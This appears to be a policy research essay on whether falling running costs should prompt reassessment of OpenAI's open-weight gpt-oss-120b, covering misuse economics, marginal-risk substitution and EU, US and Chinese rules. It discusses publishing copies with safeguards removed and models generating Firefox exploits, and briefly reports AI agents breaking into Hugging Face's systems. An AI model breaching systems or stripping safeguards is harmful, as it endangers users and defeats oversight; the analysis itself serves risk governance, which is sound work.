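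Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag may be longer in practical use than on benchmarks. Its comparison covered models with up to about 33 billion parameters, including gpt-oss-20b but not gpt-oss-120b.

gpt-oss-120b was somewhat behind the best closed models when it came out. If the trend held, a model on a gaming card should have matched it by August 2026 at the latest. AIME mathematics scores fit this. Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on gaming cards in compressed form, scored 97.7 percent against 92.5 for gpt-oss-120b, though the two tests may not have used the same questions.

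The strongest open models have instead grown larger. According to Tunguz, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes and needs eighteen 80-gigabyte processors. Buying them at $25,000 each would cost about $450,000, which falls in Zhang's Moderate tier. Renting them would cost about $36 an hour, so a person with $1,000 could run K3 privately for a little over a day.

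Smaller models may catch up with these too. In a talk covered by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman predicted that a 32-gigabyte gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, a forecast he calls conservative. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so the lag would be about 18 months, longer than the one Epoch AI measured.

Rented and hosted access could also become more expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Even in a shortage, people who already own hardware could run their copies as before.

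### Whether cheaper running creates many more attackers

The number of people who could carry out a particular misuse is roughly

*N* = *W* × *s* × *m*

where *W* is the number who want to do it, *s* is the share of them with the necessary skill, and *m* is the share of those skilled people who can afford it. A lower price changes only *m*. Suppose 1,000 people want to commit a certain fraud and 200 of them have the skill. If 180 of the 200 could already afford the tokens and a price cut raises this to 195, the number of possible attackers grows by 8 percent. If only 20 could afford them before and 60 can now, the number triples.

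For small-scale uses of gpt-oss-120b, *m* was already close to 1. Zhang's cheapest case, the $75 attack, cost enough to buy 200 million tokens when the model was released. Cheaper inference could therefore plausibly add many more attackers only for uses that need billions of tokens, such as searching thousands of programs or holding a million conversations.

A skilled team can also reduce the skill needed to misuse the model, without any change in price, by publishing a copy with the safeguards removed. People often publish altered versions of open models, mostly for ordinary purposes. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counts more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Publishing one good copy of gpt-oss-120b without safeguards could raise *s* far more than a threefold price cut raises *m*.

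Download counts don't measure how many people use the model. CloudPrice, a price-tracking site, listed about 32 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b by mid-2026. That count may include repeated downloads by automated systems, and it leaves out people who use the model through a hosting service, which may serve thousands of customers from one copy.

Laboratory skills that people learn by doing are hard to get from any copy of a model, and Zhang cites research on weapons programmes which found that such hands-on knowledge was a binding constraint. But Zhang also describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models, including o3, were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search. OpenAI's altered gpt-oss-120b scored close to o3 on several biology tests, so an altered copy might give novices similar help with questions,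 though the trial didn't test laboratory work. Any such help was already cheap in August 2025, so the price fall since then added little to it.

### What documented misuse shows about cost

Reported cases of misuse don't suggest that running costs were holding attackers back. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram uses AI to plan attacks and gain tactical advantages. The group uses mostly closed models, so it evidently found ways to get help from services with safeguards. A cheaper open model might make getting that help easier, but such a group already has access to AI.

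In autumn 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks. The rise is only weak evidence that cost had been the barrier, since better models may also have caused it.

Sexual images of real people made without consent, one of Kapoor and colleagues' two worked cases, are a stronger example because neither a lack of money nor a lack of skill prevented people from making them. The price of running a model probably matters most for harms like this, which require only the model's output.

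Counts of known misuse cases are biased towards closed models, because nobody can monitor private copies of an open one. A shortage of documented cases involving open-weight models could therefore mean that misuse is rare, or that it is common but well hidden.

An opinion article in AI Frontiers, published the same month as gpt-oss-120b, argued that there was little evidence that open models were materially raising catastrophic risk. It reasoned that the best models offered attackers only negligible advantages and that other safeguards still worked, since banks can block transactions and suppliers can control dangerous materials. The argument about safeguards still applies to biology and fraud, but the claim that attackers gain little is now much weaker in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Firefox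 for about $1,000 each.

### Newer models as substitutes

An attacker who can choose among many open models will usually take the one that gives the best results for the money. If *S* stands for all the other models and tools available and *R* for the expected harm, the marginal risk of a model *M* is

*R*(*S* with *M*) − *R*(*S*)

Each better and cheaper model added to *S* makes this difference smaller. Suppose that at some date the alternatives make 10 units of harm possible and gpt-oss-120b raises this to 11. A year later, the alternatives alone make 40 units possible, and gpt-oss-120b adds nothing to that. Its marginal risk has fallen from 1 unit to zero, while the total has risen from 11 units to 40.

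OpenAI relied on this argument at release, citing the biology scores of existing open models. But those models weren't complete substitutes. Wallace and colleagues report that both the released model and the altered one did significantly better than all three rivals on TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions about errors in laboratory protocols that aren't online. On SecureBio's tests, the altered model scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

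By late 2026 the argument was much stronger when applied to hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks, whereas OpenAI's altered gpt-oss-120b had scored below o3, a closed model seven months older than Opus 4.5. The 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with V4-Pro. With gpt-oss-120b, at its lowest price in November 2026, they would cost about $3.60 if 5 percent were output and none came from a cache. V4-Pro therefore appears to be better and no more expensive.

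gpt-oss-120b may not have been the cheapest choice for its ability even among older models. On Princeton's one listed benchmark for it, CORE-Bench Hard, it solved 11 percent of tasks with one agent program and 9 percent with another. Neither result was on the cost–accuracy frontier, so some other tested system offered a better trade-off.

#### Where substitution fails

An old model can keep an advantage for some uses. V4-Pro and K3 are cheap to use through a host, but someone who wants to run a model privately at home needs one that fits on modest hardware. For that person, gpt-oss-120b should be compared with other small models. A reassessor can find the lowest cost per success on each class of hardware, first with gpt-oss-120b included and then without it. If gpt-oss-120b costs $100 per success on one processor and the best alternative costs $60, removing gpt-oss-120b doesn't change the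 lowest cost. If the best alternative costs $150, gpt-oss-120b saves the attacker $50 per success.

Newer models can also be less useful for one kind of harm while being better at everything else. Moonshot removed hacking data before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If many developers did the same with dangerous biology, an older model trained on that material could become the best one available for biological misuse, and its marginal risk would rise with age. This is unlikely to happen with gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI also filtered its training data, removing hazardous material and roughly halving several biology datasets. But Wallace and colleagues found that the halving had no substantial effect on its biology scores, so filtering doesn't guarantee that a successor will be weaker at biology.

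AISI's results cover only cyber abilities, and the institute warns against generalizing them to other fields. To find out whether newer open models have replaced gpt-oss-120b for biological misuse, evaluators need to compare the models on the tests OpenAI used.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The speed at which substitutes appear depends largely on how quickly open models reach the level of closed ones. Estimates of the delay vary with the test:

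| Measurement | Open models tested | Months behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal cyber tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, general index, October 2025 | Best available | About 3 |
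| Epoch AI, general index, since January 2026 | Best available | 4 on average |

AISI summarises its results as a gap of 4 to 7 months between open and closed models, down from 6 to 10. The evidence that the gap exists is better than the evidence that it is shrinking, because the two ranges overlap and the newer one comes from a few models. V4-Pro also did worse on AISI's main simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

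On Epoch AI's general index, by contrast, the gap between open and closed models widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. If closed models are improving faster, a gap in months can also stay constant while the gap in ability grows. Epoch AI puts the difference since January 2026 at 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI noted that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since performed about as well as a closed model from June 2026 on three simulated networks, which suggests that open models can make such jumps. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, one as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear by about mid-2027.

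AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) similarly concludes from consumer hardware that abilities in the best models are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. That forecast depends less on price than on the arrival of new models, since making an old model cheaper to run doesn't give it abilities it lacks.

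### One model or the whole set

Low marginal risk can be misleading when several models are nearly equal. Suppose 10 units of harm are possible with model A, model B or both, and 2 units with neither. Removing only one model changes nothing because the other remains. Both developers can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although the two models together account for 8 units.

Successive releases add to the problem because each one raises the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues judged gpt-oss-120b's marginal risk small, but they caution that successive open releases could push abilities to "high or critical levels, even without any clear step change improvements". For the same reason, Tse and colleagues say developers should periodically check whether cumulative trends call for a different release threshold.

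For deliberate misuse, it is better to reassess all available open models together than one at a time, because attackers can choose among them. The reassessment would then estimate what a person with a given budget and skill could do with any of them. Cheaper processors and better serving software make many models cheaper to run at once, so reassessing a single model would capture only part of the effect. Deciding who should track all the models is harder, because no single developer controls them.

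Reassessing gpt-oss-120b alone still makes sense in three situations. The first is when a cost reduction applies to it but not to its rivals, as when chips that calculate directly with 4-bit numbers are better suited to a model trained for that format. The second is when tests show that it does some dangerous task better than any other model on similar hardware. The third is when assessing the risk of accidents, which depends on the models people use. A company that installed a cheap compressed copy of gpt-oss-120b is exposed to that copy's faults, even if it could have chosen a better model.

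### Whether defenders gain as much

Cheaper inference also helps people who look for flaws in order to fix them. Open weights are particularly useful to these defenders, who can run the model on their own machines without sending private code to another company. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The networking company Cisco has released open-weight models called Antares that search code for vulnerabilities.

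Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, calls this overstated, arguing that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. They disagree mainly about how fast defenders can adapt compared with attackers, and a simple model shows why that matters.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders use the same model, and each side finds the same share *f* of the flaws, independently of the other. Defenders fix a share *r* of those they find. The number that attackers know about and defenders haven't fixed is

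100 × *f* × (1 − *r* × *f*)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Left for attackers if defenders fix everything they find | Left for attackers if defenders fix a fifth of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | 28 |
| 60% | 24 | 53 |
| 90% | 9 | 74 |

Very cheap searching eventually helps defenders if they fix every flaw they find. It mostly helps attackers if defenders fix only a fifth, because both sides know about many more flaws and most stay open. Two copies of the same model will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours defenders who fix quickly. If the two sides found exactly the same flaws, fixing all of them would leave attackers with none, but fixing a fifth would still leave them 72 in the last row.

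Firefox's developers publish fixes to the browser's code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can read a fix, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for six Firefox releases into attacks that needed only one click from the victim. These attacks cost about $1,000 each, which is on the border between Zhang's Minimal and Low tiers. Cheaper tokens would reduce that cost. The defence is to deliver updates sooner, which depends more on testing and distribution than on the price of a model.

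Zhang cites an early poll suggesting that experts increasingly agree AI may favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. Attackers need only one exploitable flaw, while defenders have to cover every route into a system. AI tools also make mistakes, so defenders hesitate to trust them with important systems, whereas an attacker can discard a failed attempt. However, exploitation has not risen to match 2026's surge in discovered flaws, which is some evidence against an attacker advantage.

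Cheap inference probably helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. A hospital can use a language model to look for flaws in its software, but vaccines, disease surveillance and the screening of DNA orders depend on laboratories, staff and cooperation between companies. Tokens are a small part of the cost of both this work and a biological attack, so lower token prices don't help either side much.

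## What current rules require after release

None of the main rules in the European Union, the United States or China lists a fall in running cost as a reason to reassess a released model. The EU's rules come closest, because some of their triggers for reassessment are broad enough to cover a model that has become cheaper to run, even if its weights are unchanged and nobody has reported any harm. But those triggers apply only to the most advanced models, which probably don't include gpt-oss-120b.

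### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. The Act sets stricter requirements for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market, to assess and reduce those risks. The Commission expects this work to continue throughout the model's life, including while people are using it.

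OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the training took no more than about 7.5 × 10^24 operations at that precision. At a more typical 40 percent of full speed, it would have taken about 3 × 10^24, and using 8-bit numbers might double that. The model therefore seems to fall below the threshold, unless OpenAI used other models to generate a very large amount of private training data, because the Commission also counts the operations used to generate such data.

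The total doesn't grow when people run the model, so a fall in running cost can't push the model over the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the Act's criteria for doing so include the model's reach among businesses and other users. If low prices made a model very widely used, the Commission could decide to designate it, which would bring it under the heavier rules.

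The case for keeping a model in the class can weaken as the model ages. The Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of ability, and the provider of a designated model can ask for a new decision after six months. A provider could argue that its old model has fallen behind the frontier, perhaps just as many more people can afford to run it.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties for new models took effect. Providers of models already on the market before the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act exempts providers of some open-source models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models, and from appointing a representative in the EU. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it without paying, and its developer must publish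 the weights and information about the model's design and use. The Apache 2.0 licence of gpt-oss-120b appears to meet these conditions. OpenAI would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but neither requirement depends on how much the model costs to run. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

A provider of a model with systemic risk can show that it complies with Article 55 by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. Each company that signs the code writes a Framework describing how it manages risk, and a Model Report for each model explaining why the risks are acceptable.

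**Measure 1.2** requires light evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Companies choose and justify these points, which may be based on time, training compute, user access, inference compute or other factors. A company could commit to retesting whenever $1,000 buys ten times as many tokens as at release, but it could also choose fixed dates. A trigger based on inference compute wouldn't automatically respond to price, because it measures the amount of computation. If the model hasn't changed, repeating a test with the same token limit would also reveal little. The new test would need a higher limit to reflect what attackers can now afford.

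Measure 3.1 covers background information, which companies can gather by methods such as studying competing models and forecasting algorithmic efficiency. A good forecast makes a later reassessment less likely. If a developer predicted a threefold fall in cost and showed that the risk would still be acceptable, its argument holds after a fall of that size but may not after a tenfold one. Measure 4.1 similarly requires a safety margin that allows for changes after the assessment.

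Measure 3.5 requires monitoring after release. Several of its suggested methods suit open-weight models, such as watching software repositories and public forums, and supporting outside research. Price tracking isn't on the list, though the list gives only examples. Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, which they can do by publishing the weights.

**Measure 7.2** requires the Model Report to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for release would no longer hold. If that case relied on high running costs, one such condition is the appearance of a much cheaper copy with the same abilities. Falling costs are easy to foresee, so leaving that condition out would arguably breach the measure.

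**Measure 7.6** requires an updated report when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for release "has been materially undermined". The company must then repeat the full risk assessment, apart from any parts that are still appropriate. The examples of such grounds are:

- a condition listed under Measure 7.2 has come true
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance through an "increase in inference compute"
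- people are using the model in a materially different way
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
- new developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate

The company has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, with no fixed deadline. If the company itself changes the model, it has to finish the update before releasing the new version.

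Companies also have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an approved one. A model with unchanged weights would usually qualify for the first exemption, unless becoming cheaper to run counts as a change in affordances. The six-month rule also stops applying once the developer's newer models are more capable, so a model that has been getting cheaper to run for years is unlikely to get a scheduled update.

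The annual review under Measure 1.3 has no such exemptions. The company must check whether its Framework still suits the risks of its models, considering how people use them now and will probably use them over the next year. Running costs are relevant to that question. But the review covers the company's procedures and doesn't require the company to retest any particular model.

### Does a lower price count as a change?

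The answer depends partly on the meaning of "affordances", which the Code doesn't define. The term roughly means what a model's tools, computing power and surroundings allow it to do.

There are good arguments that a lower running cost should count as a material change under Measure 7.6 of the Code. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, including access to computing power, "scalability" (such as rapid inference and running many copies in parallel), the number of users, and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. A fall in running cost can increase most of these. The Code's definition of "use" also includes use by people outside the company, so a large increase in outside use could count as a material change.

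The testing rules support the same reading. A company's evaluators must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the attackers in its risk scenarios could. Longer attempts helped newer models on AISI's hacking tasks, so if those attackers can now afford much longer attempts, the original tests may understate what they can do with the model. The Code also says companies should interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

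On the other hand, the model hasn't changed, and people other than its developer caused the fall in price. Measure 7.6 gives further training and access to new tools as examples of changes in a model, and these are mostly things a developer does. Its other example, an "increase in inference compute", most naturally means that the model uses more computation on a task, which an attacker with enough money could always have paid for.

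Appendix 1.3 is also weaker evidence than it first appears. It is meant to help companies identify risks and doesn't specify when they must update a report. The relevant list is headed "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources" but doesn't show which items are affordances. The number of malicious actors sounds more like one of the "other" sources, but Measure 7.6 mentions only affordances. The Code also lets companies avoid repeating assessments that are still appropriate.

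The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different part of the Code based on the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and purpose, and whether the result is proportionate. If Measure 7.6 is read the same way, the ordinary meaning of its examples leans slightly against treating a lower price as a change in the model, but the measure's purpose favours it. Proportionality weighs against a full assessment after every price cut.

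But the rule isn't limited to these examples. It applies when something has materially undermined the case for release, whoever caused it. The most convincing reading is that a price fall requires an update if the company's case depended on high running costs and the fall is large enough to matter. OpenAI's case for gpt-oss-120b relied mainly on what an attacker with a seven-figure budget could achieve, so a threefold fall probably wouldn't require an update even if the Code applied. The same fall could require one for a larger model whose developer had assumed that few groups could run it. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding on providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

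### When monitoring ends

Monitoring under the Code lasts until the model's "retirement" from being made available on the market. A closed model is retired when the company switches it off. The developer of an open-weight model can delete its download page, but other companies may still offer the model. Many hosts offer gpt-oss-120b, for example.

The Act defines making a model available as supplying it commercially for distribution or use in the EU, and doesn't specify that the supplier must be the developer. This could mean that monitoring continues for as long as anyone sells access. A developer could reply that it has retired the model and can't control what others sell. Even if that ended its monitoring under the Code, its duty under the Act might continue, because the European Commission counts use as part of a model's lifecycle. Companies must also keep their main technical and testing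 documents for at least ten years after putting a model on the market, so the evidence for a later reassessment should still exist.

#### Models that serve as a reference for others

A new model is exempt from outside evaluation and the six-month updates if it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an approved reference model. To qualify, it must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not create materially different risks.

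A model can't serve as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. If lower running costs created such grounds, every company relying on that reference would have six months to find another or complete the work it had skipped. Cheaper processors would probably make the newer models cheaper to run too, so the same concern might apply to them.

Models on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as references without going through the Code's full assessment. gpt-oss-120b came out a few weeks after publication, so it could become a reference only if OpenAI completed the full process and sent the EU's AI Office a Model Report.

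### Who is responsible for quantized and distilled copies

If a developer quantizes or distills its own model, the European Commission treats the result as part of the original model's lifecycle, so the developer's risk assessment has to include it.

Anyone else who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For gpt-oss-120b, a third is about 10^24 operations, or 700,000 H100 hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour.

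Ordinary quantization takes a tiny fraction of the threshold, so people who upload 3-bit copies don't become providers. Even Nvidia's pruned version probably falls far short. Training usually takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Nvidia's version has 5.1 billion active parameters and was trained on 84 billion tokens, which works out to about 2.6 × 10^21 operations, or 0.25% of the threshold. This estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning that followed.

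The Commission explains the threshold partly by saying that a model's original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the model's risks. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including routine quantization by strangers. The Code also tells companies to consider all versions that together account for a model's systemic risk, including widely used ones and those with few or no safeguards. The original developer of a model with systemic risk is therefore most likely responsible for popular compressed copies. But probably nobody has a duty under Article 55 to assess compressed copies of gpt-oss-120b.

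#### Distilled models from other companies

A student model trained by another company usually shares no weights with its teacher, so it's hard to call it a modification of the teacher. When DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen models on R1's answers, it modified Qwen. The fine-tuning made the models much better at mathematics but used far less than a third of the computation used to train Qwen. The one-third test would therefore not make DeepSeek the provider of the new models, but the underlying test of a significant change in capability might.

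The European Commission's documents differ in how far they allow that argument. The guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative" and require a case-by-case assessment. The *General FAQ* treats it as the deciding test and says those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

A distilled "student" model can also stay below the systemic-risk threshold when its teacher is far above it. The student's developer must count the computation used to generate private training data, including discarded answers, but not the computation used to train the teacher. If the student turned out to be dangerous, the teacher's developer would have no clear duty to assess it, and the student's developer might not have one either. But anyone who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on the full set of risk duties and must notify the Commission.

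### Signatories and enforcement

Many of the companies with the strongest open-weight models haven't signed the Code. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Mistral among the signatories, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba or Z.AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025).

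Companies that don't sign the Code still have to obey the Act. They have to show compliance another way, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. Few companies face the heaviest duties. The safety chapter's drafters said in a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered.

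The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could stop a developer from distributing the weights but wouldn't remove copies already downloaded. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

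The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and how they had changed their risk assessments in response. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, politicians and researchers argue that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves and that the EU needs to be able to check those claims. The published accounts of the Commission's questions don't mention running costs.

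### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training gpt-oss-120b took about a thirtieth of that. Developers must publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A drop in the cost of running a model doesn't modify the model, so it doesn't require a new report.

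Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain what would prompt the company to update it. The law doesn't require companies to list a fall in running cost as a trigger, but a company that does so must then update its framework when that happens. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a single document could draw on both the EU Code and SB 53.

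New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required an annual review of a company's safety protocol to account for changes in model capabilities and industry practice. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, though most distilled models cost far less. Later amendments brought the law closer to SB 53, and its duties still don't depend on what a model costs to run.

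At the federal level, the United States relies on voluntary promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies, including OpenAI and Meta, agreed in September 2026 to a plan based on independent audits and internal controls.

### Chinese standards

China's main rules for generative AI apply to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China. So a company that hosts an open-weight model for the public there has its own duties, while a developer that only publishes weights may fall outside the rules. Under safety requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, service providers should repeat their safety assessment after an important update or upgrade to the model. Cheaper processors don't count as an update to the model, but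 a host that switched to a more heavily quantized copy would have a stronger reason to repeat the assessment.

The committee's voluntary *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) comes closer to covering cost because it grades risk partly by how widely people use a system, and use may increase as prices fall. But it doesn't set a price or level of use at which a developer must reassess a released model.

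### Developers' own frameworks

Companies' own policies mostly call for new tests when a model becomes more capable or the company releases it in a new way. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which applied when gpt-oss-120b came out, covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights. The decision to publish gpt-oss-120b was therefore a reason to test it, but a later price cut by a hosting company doesn't change how OpenAI deploys the model.

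Other developers have used training progress or time as triggers for new evaluations. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines training computation with better algorithms, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2025 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's capabilities. These time limits could catch the effects of better agent software on an old model, but neither policy mentions the price of running the model, and nor does the framework by Tse and colleagues.

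### The rules compared

| Rule | What prompts another look | Who must act | Effect of a fall in running cost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Continuous duty for models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Relevant if it materially raises systemic risk, but not a named trigger |
| EU Code, Measure 1.2 | Trigger points the company chooses | Signatory | Counts only if the company chooses a trigger that covers it |
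| EU Code, Measures 7.2 and 7.6 | Something materially undermines the case for release | Signatory | Requires an update if the case depended on high running costs |
| EU Code, six-month update | Time, for the company's most capable models | Signatory | Usually exempt, unless cheaper running changes the model's affordances |
| EU Code, Measure 1.3 | 12 months, or earlier if the Framework may be inadequate | Signatory | The company should consider it, but need not retest the model |
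| EU Code, reference models | The reference model loses its status | Signatories that relied on it | Matters only if it makes the reference model's risks unacceptable |
| EU guidelines on modified models | A significant change, usually using over a third of the original training computation | Whoever modified the model | Doesn't make anyone a new provider |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model, and an annual framework review | Frontier developer, with the review only for large ones | No duty unless the company's own framework includes one |
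| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Large frontier developer | No specific duty |
| Chinese service standards | An important model update or upgrade | Company offering the service | No specific duty |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | A more capable model or a significant change in deployment | OpenAI | No specific duty |

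## Deciding whether reassessment should be a duty and what it could change

Existing rules leave OpenAI free to decide whether to reassess gpt-oss-120b. In its August 2025 reply to METR, the company flagged cost estimates for follow-up, but no rule sets a date for that work. A duty would require someone to check, at set times or after specified events, whether the case for releasing a model still holds.

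One argument for a duty to reassess is that the developer decides alone while other people bear most of the harm. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel grant that OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss may seem sensible, but object that it relies on a "moving target" and had no external oversight. OpenAI compared the model with the alternatives available in August 2025, and both the alternatives and the cost of running the model have changed since.

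People also become able to use a published model at different times. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, distinguishes the day the weights appear from the day a particular group can use them. If a model needs a lot of computing, the group must wait until it can get the computing too. A large fall in running cost therefore works like a second release to people the first one didn't reach, and nobody has to approve it. This argument is stronger for very large models than for gpt-oss-120b, which even poor users could rent from the start.

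### What a new verdict can still change

Nobody can recall the weights, so a finding of higher risk is useful only if people can act on it in some other way.

Hosting companies can stop serving a model, and repositories such as Hugging Face can remove altered copies. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release. Tse and colleagues warn that use restrictions often don't carry over to uploaded derivatives. Researchers have developed ways to trace a copy to its parent model, though an uploader can defeat these methods with some effort. Nobody has tested how much casual misuse such removals would prevent.

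Warnings to defenders are most useful when they include the cost of an attack. Suppose a hospital can install 20 of 100 pending software fixes this week. If tests show that open models can exploit ten of the flaws for under $100 each and the rest only for thousands of dollars each, the hospital should fix those ten first. Epoch AI's estimate of about $1,000 for each Firefox attack by GLM-5.3 shows that evaluators can produce such figures. No one has tested whether hospitals and software companies would change their patching priorities in response.

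Özcan and colleagues want synthetic DNA orders screened more rigorously as AI makes expert knowledge easier to get. The case for stricter screening doesn't depend on gpt-oss-120b, so reassessing the model would add little to it. Governments might make screening compulsory sooner if a reassessment showed that cheap copies of the model give novices real help, but this too is untested.

The case for reassessment is stronger when it can inform the developer's next release decision, because the developer still controls that decision. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI made GLM-5.3 entirely by further training GLM-5.2, so tests of GLM-5.2 described the starting point for GLM-5.3. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release and five weeks before Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. The results came early enough that they could have been useful,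 although there is no public evidence that they influenced Z.AI.

Reassessing a released model can also correct the baseline for later ones, because developers justify new releases partly by comparing them with older open models. If gpt-oss-120b turns out to be more useful to attackers than OpenAI's tests suggested, a new model of similar ability adds less risk than its developer thought. Reassessment can therefore make a later release easier to justify, as well as harder. This benefit follows from how marginal risk works, so no experiment is needed to show it, but it depends on other developers reading the correction.

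### Whether newer models make the check pointless

Newer open models have probably replaced gpt-oss-120b for hacking, and a duty to reassess that ignored this would waste effort. But Commey counts a model as a substitute only if it is adequate for the specific capability, and notes that a substitute for finding software flaws may not be one for breaking into networks unaided. Nobody has published a comparison of gpt-oss-120b with newer open models on OpenAI's biology tests.

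An exit rule would deal with this. The duty could end for a particular harm once someone shows that a newer open model does at least as well on the same class of hardware for no more money. The duty to warn users about accidents should last longer, because companies may keep an old model in their products for years after attackers have lost interest in it.

### Whether small developers can afford it

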